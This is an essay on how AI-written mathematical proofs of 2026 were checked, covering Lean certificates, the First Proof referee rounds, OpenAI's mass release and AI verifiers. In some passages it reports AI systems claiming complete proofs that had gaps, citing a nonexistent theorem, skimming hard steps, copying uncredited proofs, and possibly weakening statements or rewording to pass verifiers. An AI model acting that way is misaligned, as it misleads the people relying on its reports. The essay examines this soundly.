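In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding on-off settings for n switches that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

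Both companies announced their proofs on October 26. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as, apart from a minor factor,

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any c, and the hypothesis fails. But the quantity shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is still 0.5 when n is 2^256, a 78-digit number. The algorithm will not speed up practical tasks such as scheduling deliveries, and Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

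*Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) compared the companies' papers with the documentation of their Lean proofs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the paper | n log log n / √(log n) | n log log n / √(log n) |
| What the Lean proof covered | a weaker bound, n (log log n)² / √(log n) | the main theorem |
| Computer in the Lean proof | theoretical model | theoretical model |
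| Computer in the paper | model of an ordinary computer | model of an ordinary computer |
| Who compared Lean with the paper | nobody named | AI models |

OpenAI's weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH. At n = 2^256, the quantity that multiplies n is 4 instead of 0.5, but it also shrinks to zero as n grows. Lean had therefore confirmed that ETH is false, but not the exact speed that OpenAI's paper claims.

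The choice of computer matters. Theorists usually work with very simple machines, and standard results convert their running times to those of ordinary computers with a modest increase. Even if the conversion squared the running time, it would only double the exponent, and the theorem would still refute ETH. But if the machine is defined carelessly, a Lean proof could be valid and have no bearing on ETH. For example, a machine that can multiply numbers of unlimited length in a single step can solve 3-SAT quickly by packing an enormous calculation into a few huge numbers.

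Researchers leave such gaps because the obvious steps are tedious to formalise. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow reports that Claude could formalise the clever part of a classic proof about randomised algorithms without much trouble. But the proof also relies on a computer being able to combine some strings of bits quickly, which Fortnow had thought too obvious to mention when he wrote the proof out in 2025. Proving this in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, is very complicated.

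Anthropic states in its documentation that no machine checks whether the Lean file matches the paper, and that it kept the statement file short so that a reader could check. At the time of writing, Anthropic knew of no person who had done so. Other copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof had reviewed it. Using copies hardly matters for the proof steps, because the kernel checks them, but copies of one model could easily misread the statement in the same way.

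Outsiders then narrowed the gaps. One volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Another, Carlos Toledo, pointed out on the day of the announcement that the step from the theoretical machine to an ordinary computer was informal. On November 6 he reported checks that closed this gap for both proofs, along with a Lean-checked running time for the ordinary model. He also recorded that some connecting steps were still in prose, that the checked files were modified copies of the originals, and that Claude agents had written the connecting proof. He added that the match between Lean's version of ETH and the textbook version rests on a reading of them and has not been proved.

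OpenAI also recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to examine its proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to Science, as quoted by Novaknown, the first version was "completely unreadable" and took a team ten days to rewrite. By November 28 the three had not issued a report, and Novaknown concluded that no person had confirmed either company's proof.

The human evidence is stronger than that suggests. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that were simpler but didn't achieve the best running time, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation. A proof that specialists can follow in an afternoon or a week is a different kind of evidence from a certificate, because an error in Lean's definitions wouldn't affect it.

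### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no paper. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude over months of work and released it on November 20, 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take one person more than 23 years of full-time work.

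The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence that the proof is correct. They followed four questions that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier for AI-written Lean code.

The first is whether the formal statement means the right thing. Here people had settled that before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written it for Mathlib as part of a larger project, and experts in number theory had vetted it. In two lines of code, it states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

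Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people have compiled it. The third is whether it proves Mathlib's statement or one with the same name but an altered definition. To check this, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with what the code had proved. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that all the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the proof used only the three usual axioms.

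The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. This was once a remote worry, but *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of such bugs found in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. All the checkers run on the Riemann proof accepted it. One written in Rust took 28 minutes, and Breitner's own, con-leche, took just over three.

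Several checkers could still share a flaw in Lean's logic itself. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent, a condition on which nearly all of mathematics depends.

Nobody has read the proof, yet almost no theorem of its size is more certain. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people reported that they had found problems in it using AI models.

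### A proof checker as the filter

An exact check makes sampling many candidates more useful, because the wrong ones can be reliably discarded. AlphaProof Nexus, described in a May 2026 paper, searches for Lean proofs and keeps only those that compile. It solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems that people had stated in Lean.

Suppose an AI judge with GPT-5's error rates on Hard2Verify had done the filtering instead, and the solver had submitted one proof for each problem. The judge would have passed about 8 of the 9 correct proofs and about 22 of the 344 wrong ones. If the solver had submitted a hundred proofs for each unsolved problem and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would have accepted a wrong proof for nearly all 344 problems. With Lean, the solver can make any number of attempts, and what passes is still a proof whether the success rate is 3% or 0.003%. Willison remarked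 that OpenAI gave no count of the problems it had tried and failed to solve, but for the same reason this matters little for the truth of the August results.

Formal checking can also reject correct arguments. An argument in English counts as a failure until the solver has written all of it in Lean, including the parts that Fortnow found too obvious to mention. A judge would have accepted some arguments that the solver couldn't formalise.

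Search can also favor problems that were stated incorrectly. If 1% of the 353 statements had contained a slip that made the problem easy, a solver would probably have solved those three or four before any of the hard ones, and that is a lot compared with nine real solutions. Best-of-N similarly picks persuasive wrong answers out of a large pool, but here a person needs to reread only the solved statements. The risk is greater when the solver also writes the statement because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, an agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted has an incentive to weaken what it proves.

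Formal and informal checking can also be combined. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks a written proof into small claims, translates some of them into Lean and uses the results as evidence for a grade. A Lean result counts as strong evidence only if the translation is faithful, so the translation problem arises again for each translated claim, though each translation is small.

### Whether a certificate is enough

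In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American wrote that the proof's Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. They distinguish finding any Lean proof of a theorem already stated correctly in Lean from faithfully translating a whole written argument. Finding such a proof shows that the theorem is true but leaves open whether the written argument works.

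Both positions can be right because they concern different uses of a proof. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem holds needs a correct statement and a certificate, but one who wants to adapt the written argument to another equation needs that argument to be sound, which an unrelated Lean proof doesn't establish.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every possible text faithfully. An expert can still read one short statement and see that it is right, just as a programmer can see that a particular program will halt even though no general method can predict what every program will do.

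Benjamin Friedman's objection, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), would apply even if every translation were perfect. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but considers this an appeal to authority. In his view, mathematicians come to know a result by trying and failing to refute it, which sharpens their picture of the objects. A certificate replaces that effort with a machine check and leaves the reader's picture as vague as before.

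This is a convincing account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but a weak reason for doubt. Mathematicians have always cited theorems they never worked through, trusting referees to have checked them, and referees miss errors. According to Novaknown, László Babai's fast algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it. Nesterov compares the situation to the way people rely on neural networks that play chess or recognise cats, although nobody can explain how the numbers inside them do it.

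*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) concludes that if the kernel checks the lines of a proof, reviewers can spend their time judging whether the statement is faithful, the result is significant and the proof is insightful.

### Work that cannot be formalised

Lean can't yet check some mathematics because its library lacks the necessary definitions. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* sometimes had to enter missing facts from geometry as named assumptions for its set of conjectures. Lean then confirms that the conclusion follows if those facts hold, and a person has to judge whether they do.

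Programs are harder to check because a proof about a program is a proof about a model of it. With enough work, experts can show that the model matches the program. They spent years formally proving that the code of the operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification says. AI-written models often match the software much less closely. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model how a database called etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's model passed every check, but it was essentially the textbook version of the method and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real software. Even an accurate model doesn't settle what the program should do, and its users may never have decided that.

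A proof checker can confirm only the mathematical part of a claim about the world. Lean can verify that a statistical method gives the right answer under certain assumptions, but it cannot verify that a survey's respondents told the truth or that two regions were comparable before one of them raised a tax. It also cannot verify a forecast or an argument about what a government should do. Much of what people would like AI to research is of this kind, so an AI judge, a person or an experiment has to verify it.

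## AI verifiers at work on open problems in 2026

When a verifier passes a proof of an open problem, people have no answer key or expert grade to compare the verdict with. They find out whether it was right only if someone later reads the proof closely enough. In 2026, experts read enough of these proofs closely that some of the verdicts can be compared with the experts' conclusions.

### First Proof in February

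The First Proof project tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but haven't published, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. In February 2026 the organisers released ten such problems, gave anyone a week to try them, and then published the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the results.

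OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company wrote that at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. So one of the six proofs that OpenAI had at some point considered likely to be correct was wrong.

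OpenAI used both AI and people to check its model's proofs. Staff set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. For some problems, staff also chose the best of a few attempts themselves, which is best-of-N with a person as the verifier. OpenAI still misjudged problem 2. Staff also suggested strategies for the model to retry, so it did not work entirely alone.

Aletheia, a system from Google DeepMind, did about as well. Liu reports that most of the assessors accepted six of its solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the entrants together solved over half of the problems, with varying levels of autonomy. Different people judged each company's proofs by informal standards, so the figures of five and six don't show which system was better.

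### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves, without human help, and recruited 30 mathematicians as referees. Four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, one short of the full set because of a technical fault. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

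The first two ratings count as a pass. An error is minor only if the referee is confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and wouldn't need to see the correction.

Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that have one chatbot answer a question and another check the answer, often several times (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

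| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus, mainly GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

These results are a rough test of what AI checking adds, because three of the systems used the same main model. In the ETH system, a council of models from three companies checked or improved the answers. On the nine problems that both the ETH system and ChatGPT alone answered, the ETH system passed six and ChatGPT passed four. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost. Each system ran only once, so a difference of two problems could be luck. The Princeton result is weak evidence about harnesses, because the system used a different model and the team reported technical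 faults that corrupted parts of its run.

### What the systems claimed and what the referees found

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. Judging by the editors' summaries, four of the 22 failed solutions included a clear statement that the whole result had not been proved. A fifth, from the Princeton system, began with such a statement but was then written as if the proof were complete. Half of the other 34 solutions passed, so a reader who believed every solution without such a statement would have been wrong about half the time.

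The four solutions to problem 5 show how much the systems differed in this respect. The problem asks whether a certain equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The ETH system proved that it can't, using a new method that impressed the referees. The UCLA system listed conditions that would be enough for a proof, but wrote that it hadn't shown any of them held. The Princeton system also left large gaps and acknowledged them.

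Only ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, so there can be exceptions. ChatGPT described this step as the key point of its solution. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate.

The editors' summaries don't mention ChatGPT admitting a gap in any of its five failed solutions. This may be partly because its prompt told it not to return until it had a complete proof. On problem 4, which no system solved, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such result, as all three referees noticed.

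The referees repeatedly found that the systems handled routine steps in great detail but hurried over the hardest ones. Sometimes a system claimed that a key step followed from standard arguments, or cited papers that didn't contain the result. MiniMax's solver had developed a similar habit when trained against an AI judge. The harnesses tried to check citations but missed many bad ones. On problem 2, several solutions followed a published proof closely, in places line by line, without crediting it. The mathematics was correct, so a verifier that looked only for errors would have found nothing to flag.

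### Aletheia's loop and 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia, an agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it for faults, then revises and rechecks it. The verifier's findings determine whether a proof passes and what the solver changes.

Revision can save a proof with a repairable mistake, which best-of-N would discard. But it also gives a wrong proof more chances to pass. A revision may fix the mistake, or only reword the passage so that the verifier no longer flags it. Unless the verifier can tell these two kinds of revision apart, a pass after many rounds is weaker evidence that the proof is correct than a pass on a first draft.

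Liu reports that Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its success rate was 0.6%. If Aletheia gave one final proof per problem, a judge with GPT-5's error rates on Hard2Verify would pass about 13 wrong proofs for each correct one, so experts would still have to read the proofs that pass.

The experts also have to find out whether a correct solution is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean. One of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. The proof checker could not detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

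Liu helped develop Rethlas, an open-source system with a similar loop, and gives two examples where it succeeded and a model alone did not. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone wrote a wrong proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. On a question in combinatorics, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra alone gave an incomplete answer, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found a counterexample in five hours. Liu presents these as selected results, so they show that such a loop can help but not how often it does.

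### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results by an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it has provided Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more. The announcement mentions no other method of checking the proofs. OpenAI says a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

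The figures come from several accounts of the release.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems or groups of related problems with a published result | 372 |
| Of these, fully solved according to OpenAI | about 234 (63%) |
| Of these, solved in special cases only | about 100 (27%) |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised within days | 14 |
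| Remaining manuscripts whose main result OpenAI had formalised in Lean | 300 of 719 (42%) |

The figure of 4,000 is from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The shares that OpenAI claims to have solved are from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and the number formalised in Lean is from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

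The model thus produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues call this extremely impressive but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. They add that only ten proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other 3,600 or so problems, outsiders don't know how many wrong proofs the model wrote or what kept them out of the release. Without the rejected proofs, they can't calculate how often OpenAI's checks passed a wrong proof or rejected a correct one.

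The 42% of manuscripts with Lean proofs are much safer than the rest, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that the code in about 38 papers doesn't state the main theorem. Excluding those papers lowers the share to roughly 36%, provided that the remaining formal statements match the original problems.

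Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one wrong sign led to three withdrawals. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. When the same model writes hundreds of related papers, one mistake can spread through several of them before anyone has read the first. So a count of faulty papers may overstate the number of separate mistakes, but an undetected mistake can also do more damage.

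The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure counts only the errors that someone had found and OpenAI had acted on within days. As a full error rate, it would be very low for new research. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to assess 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, properly reading the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof of their main result would take one expert more than 600 working days.

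That is not an impossible amount of work for a whole profession, but each paper needs specialists in its own area, and they may prefer to spend the time on their own research. First Proof needed 30 referees for ten problems. It found them by asking the problems' authors for names and sending out several rounds of invitations, and it gave them research funding.

### Eleven papers, and a mistake in each

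Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, which proposes possible errors and then checks each one separately, on eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems. (Liu's notes indicate that the preprints came from the October release.) The team used GPT-6 Astra for this, after deliberately using weak models in its benchmark tests. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision.

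Errors in all eleven papers are hard to reconcile with an error rate anywhere near 2.4%. The papers weren't a random sample, and proofs of central results may contain more difficult steps than other proofs. Still, there were probably few early revisions because people had read little of the release closely.

The Hard2Verify graders would fail all eleven papers under their strict standard, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true would pass them all. A false-acceptance rate measured under one standard can therefore be useless under the other.

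The result also doesn't show how many errors OSVerify missed in the same papers. One error is enough to show that a paper needs revision, but correcting it doesn't rule out others.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify to search for new proofs, pairing it with an open-source problem solver and no formal proof checker. The system proved three open statements in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that links number theory to other fields. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts later confirmed them. These are successes on hard problems, but a false-acceptance rate can't be calculated from three correct proofs. Calculating the rate would require a record of every proof that OSVerify passed during such searches, including the wrong ones.

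### Twelve clean reviews of the Manin draft

The Manin constant proof passed twelve AI reviews before OSVerify found an error in it. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 times. Even with a 22% chance per review, all twelve would miss it only about 5% of the time. The true chance was therefore probably lower than 22%, and more reviews of the same kind would have been a poor way to look for the error. Nie and colleagues report that human reviewers had missed it too.

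The comparison with OSVerify, which ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, is possible only because OSVerify found an error that the other reviewers missed. If it had missed the error too, all the reviewers would have appeared to succeed on this draft.

The same team also reports that the problem solver, paired with OSVerify, reproduced the Manin result by automatically rejecting ineffective strategies. GPT-6 Astra Pro had needed several rounds of prompting from mathematicians to reach that result.

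The evidence for OSVerify's work on research papers comes almost entirely from people who helped to build it. Liu is an author of the OSVerify paper, of the notes that describe these cases and of the Manin proof. The two accounts differ on which models carried out the twelve reviews. Nie and colleagues name Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, while Liu names Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Other mathematicians can check the reported errors, so none of this casts much doubt on them. The developers' involvement matters more for the choice of examples, since they have more reason to write about papers in which their tool found something than about those in which it failed.

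### Checking papers that are already published

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician with no verifier of his own to promote, reports encouraging results in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five mistakes were real. In some cases, there was a counterexample to a theorem as stated.

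One of the five was his own. He had long wondered whether a calculation in a 2023 paper of his was entirely right, so he asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check it. The model found that the proof of one theorem described certain maps incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author, a former PhD student, had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier.

Five correct flags out of five are good evidence that most flags from this kind of check are correct. If only half were, five in a row would happen about 3% of the time. But if 70% were, it would happen about 17% of the time, so the result doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Castillo-Ramirez also judged the flags himself, and he had suspected at least one of the papers beforehand.

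For him, the main advantage is that a flag takes little work to check. If someone says that a lemma fails when n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. This difference, which OSVerify also relies on, makes AI useful for finding errors even if its passes are unreliable, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss and a correct flag improves the literature. He suggests that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper and have referees examine any specific objections.

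He does not treat the other papers as correct, since he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in them. A clean report on a published paper may also add less assurance than it seems to, because referees have already caught many of the obvious mistakes and those that remain are likely to be harder to find.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

These cases include only errors that somebody noticed. If the verifier and every reader accept a wrong proof, it looks the same as a correct one, so the observed number of false acceptances is a minimum. That number tends to rise as papers are read more, so a heavily studied paper can look worse than one nobody has opened.

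A method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many errors checkers missed. Suppose two people check the same set of papers separately. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second person found half of the errors that the first found, and so has probably found about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five that both missed.

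This works only if the two checks are independent. If both checkers tend to notice the same errors, the overlap is too large and the estimate of the total is too low. Two AI verifiers would therefore be a poor pair, because AI models share many mistakes. A person and an AI would probably be better. For example, ChatGPT and a co-author each found the mistake in Castillo-Ramirez's paper. Researchers could pick fifty of OpenAI's October manuscripts at random, run OSVerify on them, and have specialists referee the same fifty without seeing OSVerify's output.
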